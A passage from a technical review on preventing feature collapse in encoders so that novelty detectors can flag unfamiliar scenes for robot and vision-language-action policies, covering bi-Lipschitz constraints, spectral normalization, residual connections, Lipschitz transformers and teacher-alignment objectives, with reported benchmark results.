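The bi-Lipschitz constraint sets a lower and an upper limit on the distance between two inputs' features, relative to the distance between the inputs themselves. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, because two different inputs can no longer share the same features. The upper limit prevents harmless camera noise from moving the features far from any familiar ones. A monitor needs both limits, because an encoder that outputs zero for every image satisfies any upper limit, and one that magnifies noise a thousandfold can satisfy a lower limit.

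Suppose every ordinary scene lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some demonstration, and a novel scene lies at least $D$ from all of them. The ordinary scene's features are then at most $L_2\varepsilon$ from the nearest stored features, and the novel scene's are at least $L_1 D$ away. A nearest-neighbour score separates the two without error whenever

$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon} > \frac{L_2}{L_1}.$$

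A guarantee is therefore more useful when the ratio of its two limits is smaller. It covers only distances between unscaled features, not the distances Sun and colleagues measure after scaling every vector to length one. It also doesn't ensure that $d$ measures anything that matters to a robot.

Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), replaces a classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process so that the output layer also responds to distances between features. The Gaussian process gives each input a variance $v$, and SNGP divides the class scores by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $\pi$ is the usual constant. With two classes and a score of 4, the classifier is 98% confident if $v=0$, but only 79% if $v=20$.

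SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine functions, 1,024 in the image experiments, and learns a weight for each. The weakness of this approximation is that, with enough data, training determines all the weights precisely, and the variance shrinks even where there are no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was very high in the gap, but with a million it was as low there as beside the data. Their method, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), represents the training set by a few learned points in feature space, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high.

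### Penalizing the gradient

The 2020 paper that named feature collapse also introduced DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification). DUQ keeps a centroid in feature space for each class $c$, and its confidence in that class is a kernel value $K_c(x)$ that falls as the features move away from the centroid. To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2 .$$

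The gradient measures how quickly the summed kernel values change with the input. The two-sided penalty applies when this change is too fast or too slow, so the network cannot ignore its input altogether. A one-sided penalty would apply only when the change is too fast.

This penalty is still a weak substitute for a lower limit, because it only requires the output to change in some direction at each point. For example, the output $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ ignores $x_2$ completely but incurs no penalty, since its gradient has length one everywhere. The penalty also acts only at training inputs, so it gives no assurance about novel ones.

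The penalty is also awkward to train with. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, and DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as an ordinary network. DUQ's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was 0.940, against 0.932 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ's training to converge. Liu and colleagues replaced the centroids with a Gaussian process and kept the penalty. Their version trained on CIFAR-100 but detected house numbers slightly less well than the ordinary network, at 0.777 against 0.799.

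### Spectral normalization gives the upper limit

A weight matrix $W$ stretches some directions more than others. Its largest stretching factor is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. After each training step, spectral normalization estimates this value as $\hat\sigma$ and applies the rule

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{\hat\sigma}\,W & \text{if } \hat\sigma > c,\\[4pt] W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

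Common activation functions such as ReLU never increase distances, so a layer with its activation stretches them by at most $c$.

The method estimates $\hat\sigma$ by power iteration, because finding it exactly at every step would be slow. Power iteration multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that $W$ stretches most soon dominates. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 and a starting vector split equally between the two directions, the estimate begins at 2.24 and reaches 2.98 after one round. The weights change little between training steps, and Liu and colleagues found one round per step sufficient. DUE takes about 3% longer to train than an ordinary network.

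Spectral normalization does not prevent collapse by itself, since a matrix of zeros satisfies the limit for any $c$. Rescaling can even weaken faint responses further, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. With $c=0.95$, singular values of 3 and 0.01 become 0.95 and about 0.003. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering only the singular values above the limit. In this example, that would leave the 0.01 almost unchanged, but it would not raise it.

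### The residual connection gives the lower limit

A residual block adds its input to the output of a learned branch $g$, so it computes $b(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose the branch changes distances by a factor of at most $c$, with $c$ below 1. The branch can then cancel only part of the difference between two inputs:

$$\lVert b(x)-b(x')\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x-x'\rVert - \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

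The same reasoning gives an upper limit of $1+c$. Stacking blocks multiplies the limits, so ten blocks keep distances between $(1-c)^{10}$ and $(1+c)^{10}$ times the original.

| Branch limit $c$ | Lower limit, ten blocks | Upper limit, ten blocks | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 | $6 \times 10^{12}$ |

With $c = 0.1$, a nearest-neighbour score is certain to detect a scene that lies 7.4 times farther from the demonstrations than ordinary scenes do. Setting $c = 0.9$ also satisfies the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but the scene would have to lie six trillion times farther, which is too far for the guarantee to be useful.

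Setting $c$ to one divided by the number of blocks keeps the overall limits near 0.37 and 2.7 at any depth, but each block in a deep network can then change its input only slightly. Liu and colleagues warn that too small a limit on each block pushes the blocks towards copying their input, which leaves the network less able to learn the task.

The guarantee disappears at $c=1$. The branch $g(x)=-x$ satisfies that limit but cancels its input, so the block outputs zero for every input. Liu and colleagues' formal statement includes $c=1$, but its lower bound is then zero, which doesn't rule out collapse.

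### Invertible networks

An invertible network gives different inputs different features, since each input can be reconstructed exactly from its features. One common design splits the input into two halves $a$ and $b$ and outputs $(a,\ b+F(a))$, where $F$ is any network. Since the output includes $a$, subtracting $F(a)$ from the second half recovers $b$.

Invertibility rules out exact collapse but allows severe shrinking. If $F(a)=1000a$, the layer compresses one direction to about a thousandth of its length, even though it loses no information. A useful lower limit on distances therefore also requires a limit on $F$.

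An invertible encoder must also output as many numbers as it receives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the full covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis score on the encoder's features would take about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that these networks need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train, and they chose spectral normalization with residual connections instead.

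### The limits that researchers use

Published image classifiers do not stay below $c=1$. Liu and colleagues set the limit on each layer to 6, while van Amersfoort and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues set it to 3. Liu's and van Amersfoort's groups both looked for the lowest value that did not hurt accuracy. They used a Wide ResNet with two convolutions in each branch, so a limit of 3 per convolution allows a branch to stretch distances ninefold. Over the network's twelve blocks, the theory then gives an upper limit of about $10^{12}$ and no lower limit.

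Liu and colleagues reply that they seek only approximate preservation, and that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable". Residual connections can also help without a guarantee, for a geometric reason. To cancel the difference between two inputs, the residual branch must produce a change in almost exactly the opposite direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an unrelated change is usually close to perpendicular, and adding a perpendicular change makes the total difference larger. Collapse therefore requires training to favour cancellation. This may well happen for variation that hurts the network's predictions, but there is no particular reason to expect it for changes that the demonstrations never contain.

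Batch normalization weakens the constraint further. This common layer divides each channel of the features by its standard deviation over the training data and multiplies the result by a learned factor $\gamma$. It can therefore stretch distances by up to

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x)_i}}\right| .$$

Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretching factors of up to about 12 in the batch normalization layers of trained networks, and 95% of the channels had a factor above one. Batch normalization can undo spectral normalization when it directly follows a convolution. Halving the convolution's weights also halves the standard deviation that batch normalization divides by, so the output stays the same. SNGP limits only the convolutions. DUE fixes this by limiting the batch normalization layers too.

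Downsampling is harder to fix. Most image networks halve the image's height and width several times, and a standard ResNet does this on the residual connection by keeping one position from each two-by-two patch. A change confined to the other three positions never passes through that connection. Mukhoti and colleagues average the four positions instead, so each one has some influence. Averaging still erases a fine checkerboard, because its light and dark squares cancel out.

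No redesign of the downsampling can remove this problem completely, because a continuous map from thousands of numbers to a few hundred must send some different inputs to the same output. But photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the network may still separate the images that occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lewis Smith and others, which concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images. Keeping only those parts blurs an image, which would leave a blue spatula beside a towel visible but might erase a thin cable.

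### What the experiments attribute to the constraint

The best-known evidence for the constraint comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues, who reported that it raised AUROC from 0.498 to 0.959 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. In the same test, it raised the AUROC of another method, whose constrained version is called DUE, from 0.876 to 0.958.

However, the unconstrained encoder was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet. The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.932 for an ordinary Wide ResNet without a Gaussian process or spectral normalization, so the change of architecture may account for most of the improvement.

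Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the constraint by training each network with and without spectral normalization, and with and without the Gaussian-process output. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training data | Novel inputs | Neither | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
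| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Requests to a chatbot | Requests outside its services | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

Adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process changed the result by −0.004 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.011 on CIFAR-100, both within the variation between training runs. This does not refute the DUE result, because SNGP does not train its encoder on the marginal likelihood, the objective that rewards bunched features. Spectral normalization may matter more when the encoder is trained on that objective.

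The gains on text and DNA are clearer, but the bi-Lipschitz theory does not explain them. The DNA network has one convolution, a pooling layer and a dense layer, with no residual connections and a spectral norm limit of 10. In the chatbot experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, and constrained only a dense layer near the output, where there is no residual connection. Neither setup has the lower bound that is supposed to prevent collapse. Spectral normalization must have helped in some other way, perhaps as ordinary regularization.

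Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether a constrained encoder needs a special output layer. Their method, DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty), trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class in a single pass through the training data, and treats low density as a sign of novelty. The classifier's probabilities can still be used to measure ambiguity, such as when a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9. DDU achieved an AUROC of 0.979 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.937 for DUQ and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. An engineer could use the same method on a robot policy, since the encoder's training doesn't depend on the choice of novelty score.

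Their ablations show what happens to the density score when they remove parts of the recipe:

| Network | Spectral normalization | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | No | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | No | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
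| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Spectral normalization changed almost nothing without residual connections, as the theory predicts, but helped noticeably in two of the four tests when they were present. Changing the architecture had a larger effect than spectral normalization in every test except the last, where the two effects were similar. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably contribute more than spectral normalization. But VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet also differ in depth, width and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections. DDU's averaging of patches and its altered activation function may also account for some of the gain in the second row.

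These tests all use small photographs. On the larger images of ImageNet, with novel images from a collection designed to fool classifiers, DDU scored 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network. Both results beat the ordinary confidence score, which was close to chance, but they are too low for a dependable monitor.

The constraint had little effect on these classifiers' accuracy. SNGP classified 76.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network, and DDU matched its unconstrained counterpart on CIFAR-10. An engineer training a residual image encoder from scratch therefore gives up little by adding the constraint, so it can be worth adding even though the benefit is uncertain and may be small.

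### Calibration under distribution shift

Postels and colleagues raised a different objection in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They found that methods of this kind were good at detecting OOD inputs, but that when inputs drifted gradually away from the training data, the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the model was wrong. A robot's surroundings often change gradually, as when daylight fades or a lens gets dirty, so a monitor that only recognises completely unfamiliar scenes would miss many of the changes that matter.

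Liu and colleagues partly answered this with their results. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a classifier is 80% confident in a group of images but gets only 60% right, that group's gap is 0.20. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the error was 0.258 for the ordinary network and 0.060 for SNGP.

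The constraint contributes little to this improvement. The Gaussian process without spectral normalization reached 0.059, while spectral normalization without the Gaussian process gave 0.268, slightly worse than the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues also tune the scale of the Gaussian process's variance on held-out familiar data, which they note acts much like a standard method for correcting overconfidence.

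The bi-Lipschitz inequality relates distances between features to distances between inputs, so it ensures only that the features change when the input does. That is no reason to expect good calibration, which requires evidence about errors, such as recorded rollouts under mild disturbances.

### Transformers and VLAs

VLAs are built largely from transformers, which makes the guarantee harder to obtain. A transformer represents an image or sentence as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Its self-attention step replaces each token with a weighted average over the sequence, with weights that depend on products between tokens. Because of these products, standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

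An example with three single-number tokens, $t$, $M$ and $-M$, shows why. Suppose attention replaces the first token with an average of all three, weighting each token $x_j$ in proportion to $e^{t x_j}$. At $t=0$ the weights are equal and the average is zero. With $M=10$, increasing $t$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the average to about 5.8, so attention stretches the change about 58 times. With $M=100$, increasing $t$ from 0 to 0.01 stretches the change about 5,750 times, and this factor grows without limit as $M$ increases.

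Real pixel values have a fixed range, so over the images a trained transformer can receive, there is a finite limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in the image. Making that limit small enough to be useful is difficult. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) still describes enforcing such limits as challenging, although it points to recent progress on exact limits for the softmax function that produces the attention weights.

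Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a limit, enforced throughout training, on how much they could stretch the distances between inputs. They altered the attention step and the residual connections to give each a known limit, removed layer normalization, and constrained every weight matrix. A small model trained on Shakespeare's text, with an overall limit below 2, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. A 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text, with a limit below 10, reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary transformer, they had to let the calculated limit rise to $10^{264}$.

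That figure overstates how much the network stretches distances in practice, because it combines the worst case for every component, and real inputs rarely trigger them all at once. On one batch of text, the largest internal value in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The constraint clearly helped, but a limit of $10^{264}$ is too loose for a monitor to base a guarantee on.

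Newhouse and colleagues also found that standard constraints such as spectral normalization gave better accuracy for the same limit with the Muon optimizer, which controls the size of each weight update, than with the more common AdamW. In a small image classifier, Muon and their own constraint lowered the limit from 7,619 to 15 at the same accuracy of about 45%. Better training methods may therefore narrow the gap for larger models.

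These results concern only the upper limit, whereas feature collapse is a failure of the lower one. Transformers do have residual connections, around both the attention step and the small network that follows it. Twelve transformer blocks therefore contain 24 learned branches, and holding each to $c=0.1$ would keep distances between 0.08 and 9.8 times the original. The 145-million-parameter results give no reason to think a large transformer could perform well under so tight a constraint. Averaging the tokens afterwards, as Keller and colleagues did to obtain features from SmolVLA, would remove the lower limit anyway, because different sequences can have the same average.

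Pretraining also makes these constraints hard to apply, because engineers usually start a VLA from a network that someone else trained without them. If a layer has a spectral norm of 20, reducing it to 0.95 shrinks the layer's output about twentyfold, so the layers after it receive much smaller inputs than they were trained on. The engineer would have to retrain much of the network or constrain only the layers added for the robot, which cannot recover information that the earlier layers discard.

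Liu and colleagues left BERT's transformer layers unconstrained. They found that pretraining on general text already made BERT preserve distances well, and that further constraints could harm its predictions. Their chatbot monitor worked well even after fine-tuning, unlike Yang and colleagues' DINOv2 detector, perhaps because telling 150 kinds of request apart takes many features. A VLA fine-tuned on one task in one room may be more like the DINOv2 detector.

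## The case for extra training objectives that keep features rich

Limits on the weights are hard to apply to a pretrained VLA. A different remedy leaves the weights free and gives the encoder something more to learn. The engineer adds an auxiliary objective, a loss that the encoder can reduce only by keeping information that the actions don't require:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

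The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the extra loss counts. The loss works with any architecture, including transformers. After training, the engineer can usually delete any components used only to compute the loss, so the policy runs as fast as one trained without it. The argument for this approach is that task training loses information because it doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it, and the extra loss does.

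### How the extra losses work

With a reconstruction loss, a second network called a decoder tries to redraw the observation from the features, and training penalises the squared error. Suppose two demonstration images $o$ and $o'$ have identical features. The decoder then outputs the same picture for both. Its best choice is their average, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert o-o'\rVert^2/4$ on each, so merging training images has a price. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L_D$ and redraws both images to within an error $e$, the triangle inequality gives

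$$\lVert f(o)-f(o')\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert - 2e}{L_D}.$$

This inequality resembles the lower half of the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but it is informative only for images that the decoder reconstructs well. Training makes $e$ small on the demonstrations. On a novel scene, $e$ may exceed half the distance between the images, and the inequality then places no limit on how close their features can be.

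Reconstruction also favours features that cover many pixels. Suppose half the images contain a spatula that covers 1% of the pixels and changes their brightness by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the spatula adds about 0.0006 to the mean squared error. Ignoring a brightness change of 0.1 across the whole image, that also occurs in half the images, adds 0.0025, four times as much.

Contrastive losses need no decoder. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, describe the usual recipe. The encoder processes two related inputs, such as two random crops $x_i$ and $y_i$ of one image, and training rewards it for matching them among $K$ candidates:

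$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}} = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(x_i,y_j)}}\right],$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two feature vectors. If the encoder gives every image the same features, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is 0. Perfect matching brings the loss down to $-\log K$, or about $-5.5$ for 256 images. The loss therefore penalises merging different images. It also teaches the encoder to ignore the alterations that separate the two versions of an image. If training alters the colours at random, the encoder learns to disregard colour, and a monitor may then miss a new tablecloth.

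Bootstrapping losses train the network to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of its encoder gives to a related input, without comparing them with the features of other images. Blocking the gradient through the copy keeps the features from all collapsing to a single point.

An alignment loss uses a frozen teacher, a vision network that somebody has already trained on much more varied images. If $h_j$ is the policy's feature vector for image patch $j$ and $t_j$ is the teacher's, a typical loss is

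$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = -\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j),\,t_j\big),$$

where the projector $P$ converts between the two feature sizes. A relational loss instead compares how similar pairs of patches are in each network. Rotating all the policy's features together leaves every pairwise similarity unchanged, so the policy can keep the coordinates that its later layers depend on. *Multi-View Relational Distillation for Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that matching relations preserved the link between words and image patches better than matching features directly. Those experiments used vision-language models, not robot policies.

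### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues measured novelty detection itself, which makes their image-classification experiments the most direct evidence for this approach. They wanted to counter domain-sensitivity collapse, the loss of domain information in classifiers trained on one kind of image. Their teacher is a frozen DINOv2 network, with features $u(x)$. They subtract the overall mean $\mu$ from the mean of each class, place the differences in the columns of a matrix $U$, and remove the directions that those columns span:

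$$P_{\text{cls}} = U(U^\top U+\epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top, \qquad u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P_{\text{cls}})\big(u(x)-\mu\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant for stability. With seven classes of satellite image, this step removes at most six of the teacher's 384 directions. The classification loss already trains the student to tell classes apart, so the extra loss targets what remains, such as texture and style. A small two-layer network, the head, predicts $u_{\text{dom}}$ from the student's features, and the extra loss is one minus the cosine between prediction and target. Yang and colleagues discard the teacher and the head after training, and the method never uses novel images.

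The table gives their averages over eight datasets for a ResNet-50. Each number is the percentage of familiar images flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, teacher-guided | Withheld classes, ordinary training | Withheld classes, teacher-guided |
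|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |
| ViM | 26.43 | 15.65 | 70.12 | 60.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |

On other domains, the error fell by 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis score and 10.78 for ViM. Yang and colleagues report a fall of 12.87 points for the nearest-neighbour score, but the averages in their results differ by 12.27.

Effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. On the other, the garbage images, it fell from 79.0 to 64.9. On the satellite images, it rose from 8.1 to 15.9, while the Mahalanobis error on other domains dropped from 13.7% to 1.8%. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 raised that error to 4.8%, so a stronger extra loss is not always better.

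Classification accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. It rose by 7.7 points on the rock dataset and 4.8 on the food dataset, and changed by less than 0.2 points on four others. Only the yoga classifier got much worse, falling from 84.8% to 80.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra loss may conflict with the fine distinctions between yoga poses.

The choice of objective matters. Yang and colleagues also tried a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The Mahalanobis error on other domains was 32.02%, higher than with ordinary training. This is unsurprising, because pulling a class together trains the encoder to discard variety within it.

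The frozen teacher detects inputs from other domains very well, with a Mahalanobis error of 1.09%, but it detects withheld classes badly, with an error of 81.21% on average and 100% on colon tissue. An engineer concerned only with changes of domain would therefore do better to run the frozen teacher beside the classifier, if the hardware can run both. The guided student is useful because it detects withheld classes better than the teacher does and needs no second network.

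Robot data also give some support for using broadly pretrained features directly. *DistAL* (2026) compares how well different OOD scores predict VLA failure and finds that nearest-neighbour distance between the base VLA's SigLIP features predicts it best. SigLIP is a vision encoder trained to match images with text.

The worrying result for VLA engineers comes from a student initialized from DINOv2. Teacher guidance during fine-tuning lowered its Mahalanobis error on other domains only from 22.30% to 21.46%, still far above the frozen original's error. Yang and colleagues think the teacher was too similar to the student to contribute much. That explains why the student learned little, but not why it failed to keep what it already had. The trainable head may have learned to recover the teacher's features from faint traces in the student's, which would satisfy the loss without strengthening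 those traces.

### Don't Blind Your VLA

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) applied teacher alignment to OpenVLA, a policy built on the vision-language model Prismatic. They first looked for signs that action training had damaged the features.

Kachaev and colleagues showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives and asked "Do you see…?", ending with the object's name. They recorded the internal vector at the name and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the middle layers, the three objects formed separate clusters in Prismatic and in another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, but the clusters overlapped in OpenVLA. This evidence is qualitative, because t-SNE distorts large distances, and they call the plots "illustrative only". It is also only indirect evidence about visual features, because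 the vectors belong to a word in the question, not to the image patches.

The attention maps show which image patches the model draws on when it processes the question. Qwen2.5-VL focused on the object named in the question, while OpenVLA's attention was spread over the background and other objects. OpenVLA was built on Prismatic, not Qwen2.5-VL, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of action training.

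Kachaev and colleagues' numerical tests are more informative. In one, OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot that had to put a carrot on the board showing a named symbol, while Prismatic answered questions about the same scenes. Prismatic was right for 48% of traffic signs and 62% of public-information signs, compared with 29% and 24% for OpenVLA. Both scored 69% for colours. The comparison is imperfect because answering and acting are different tasks, although the carrot was made easy to grasp. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on frozen features to recognise 100 kinds of object. It reached 79.9% accuracy with the original OpenVLA features and 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task.

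To counter the loss, they aligned the image tokens at layer 16 of OpenVLA's language-model backbone with the final features of C-RADIOv3, a vision network distilled from several others. They used the cosine loss with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a frozen projector, and trained on 1,400 simulated pick-and-place demonstrations. With alignment, the linear classifier reached 82.1%, above its score on the original features.

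The table shows success rates for 11 of the 13 shifts they tested.

| Shift | Ordinary fine-tuning | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen object | 49% | 61% |
| Reworded instruction | 74% | 83% |
| Several objects | 28% | 35% |
| Unseen receptacle | 73% | 75% |
| Weak texture change | 67% | 70% |
| Strong texture change | 55% | 67% |
| Weak image noise | 71% | 79% |
| Strong image noise | 56% | 60% |
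| New object position | 43% | 58% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34% | 38% |
| Object moved during the task | 23% | 20% |

Averaged over the conditions of each type, success rates rose from 53% to 61% for semantic shifts, from 66% to 72% for visual shifts, and from 33% to 39% for changes in execution. Instead freezing OpenVLA's visual encoder during fine-tuning gave success rates between 1% and 5%.

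Kachaev and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

| Variant | Semantic | Visual | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61% | 72% | 39% |
| Align the visual encoder instead of the backbone | 55% | 66% | 38% |
| Align early backbone layers | 51% | 66% | 38% |
| Align late backbone layers | 54% | 69% | 36% |
| Trainable projector | 54% | 71% | 32% |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 54% | 63% | 34% |
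| Contrastive loss instead of cosine | 57% | 64% | 36% |
| DINOv2 as teacher | 57% | 69% | 37% |

They think the trainable projector did worse because it learned to imitate the teacher on its own, leaving the policy's features uncorrected. The same shortcut may explain the disappointing results of Yang and colleagues' DINOv2 student, which also had a trainable head, but neither group tested this.

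A poor teacher can cancel the benefit of an extra training objective. With SigLIP as the teacher, Kachaev and colleagues report a semantic success rate of 54% in their summary, but their five detailed results average 40%, below the 53% achieved by ordinary fine-tuning.

They measured generalization, which does not show whether the features can be used to detect novelty. An aligned policy might handle a new texture because its features encode the texture and its later layers compensate for it. Or its features might not encode texture at all, in which case a novelty score computed from them would miss the change. The improved linear classifier supports the first explanation, but only a detection test on the aligned features could settle the question.

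### Reconstruction and contrast in imitation learning

Researchers tried auxiliary losses on smaller robot policies well before VLAs were common. *Crossway Diffusion* (Li, Belagali and colleagues, 2023) added a reconstruction loss to a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. Decoders reconstruct the camera images and the robot's state from a layer inside the action generator, so this layer must support both reconstruction and action generation. The reconstruction loss has a weight of 0.1.

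The largest gain, from 64.3% to 80.0% success, came on a simulated task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, with demonstrations from people of varying skill. On the other nine simulated datasets, the change was between 0 and 2.4 points. A real arm lifted a rubber duck in 95% of 20 trials, up from 80%, and sorted four ducks in 8 of 10 trials, up from 7. Li and colleagues measured task performance. They show the real policy working despite unfamiliar objects and a blocked camera, but they did not test whether those changes could be detected from its features.

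The benefit of reconstruction depended on which layer fed the decoder. Reconstructing from the image encoder's output, before the action generator, raised success on the hammer task to only 76.4% and did not help on a block-pushing task. The choice of layer matters even more for a monitor, because a decoder attached early does not train later layers to retain information. A score computed near the actions would therefore gain little from it.

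When Li and colleagues replaced reconstruction with a contrastive loss on random crops, success at fitting a square nut onto a peg fell from 93.5% to 3.5%. They don't establish the cause, but random crops shift objects within the frame, and an encoder that learns to ignore such shifts may lose the object positions needed to place the nut.

In a broader comparison, Chen and colleagues tested five auxiliary losses on ten simulated control tasks and games, both as pretraining and alongside imitation. Well-tuned image augmentation, which trains on randomly altered images, improved most runs of plain behaviour cloning more than any of the losses did. Used alongside imitation, all five losses slightly raised the average return in a simulated running task, from 690 to between 716 and 724, but they lowered the score on training levels of a fruit-collecting game from 18.3 to between 6.6 and 17.0.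 *Understanding Representations Pretrained with Auxiliary Losses for Embodied Agent Planning* (2023) also found that features from simple imitation transferred to new tasks better than features from more complex objectives. Both studies measured task performance, not detection.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that is also relevant to monitors. In a platform game, their contrastive encoder attended mainly to the background, because its shape is an easy way to tell frames apart, and less to the obstacles, which determine the right action. In a task with a fixed background, the same loss made the encoder attend to the moving parts. An encoder that attends mainly to the background is poor for control. It might suit a monitor that detects changes of scenery, but it would be a bad choice for detecting a small object on a familiar table.

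### Which teachers help a VLA

Results on VLAs have become less favourable to teacher alignment since Kachaev and colleagues' study. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a stronger VLA than OpenVLA, on 16 simulated tasks with each of 14 teachers. None of the 11 teachers that were standard vision encoders raised success in ordinary scenes by more than 1 percentage point, and each lowered it by 10 to 39 points in scenes with added objects and altered textures and lighting.

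Short experiments can miss the problem. With VGGT, an encoder trained on 3D geometry, the aligned policy led by 5.25 points in ordinary scenes after 5,000 training steps. That lead was gone by 25,000 steps, and after 50,000 the policy was 12.88 points worse in altered scenes. Most of its failures were positioning errors during grasping.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the teacher's features and the robot's actions. For each demonstration state, they find the ten nearest states from the same task in the teacher's feature space and compare the expert's next 50 actions. If the neighbours' actions differ 30% as much as those of random states, the teacher scores 0.7. Across the 14 teachers, this score correlated at 0.87 with the aligned policy's success in altered scenes. Every standard encoder scored lower than π0.5 before alignment, so aligning π0.5 with one made its features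 worse for acting. Alignment with DINOv2 harmed π0.5 but helped a variant of OpenVLA that scored lower than DINOv2, which may explain the gains Kachaev and colleagues saw. The study measured only task success. It also covered a relational loss, which matches the policy's attention between patches to the teacher's.

Choosing a teacher by this score could help the policy but make a monitor worse at detecting novelty. The score is highest when the teacher groups scenes by the action they require, and such a teacher may embed a towel with a spatula very close to a towel without one.

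In *FiberTune*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the conflict by leaving alone the features that determine the action. During training, they use a linear model to predict the action from the policy's averaged image features, remove the directions this model uses, and align only the remainder with a frozen teacher. This resembles teacher-guided training, except that it removes action directions from the student's features instead of class directions from the teacher's. A further loss rewards high effective rank in the remainder.

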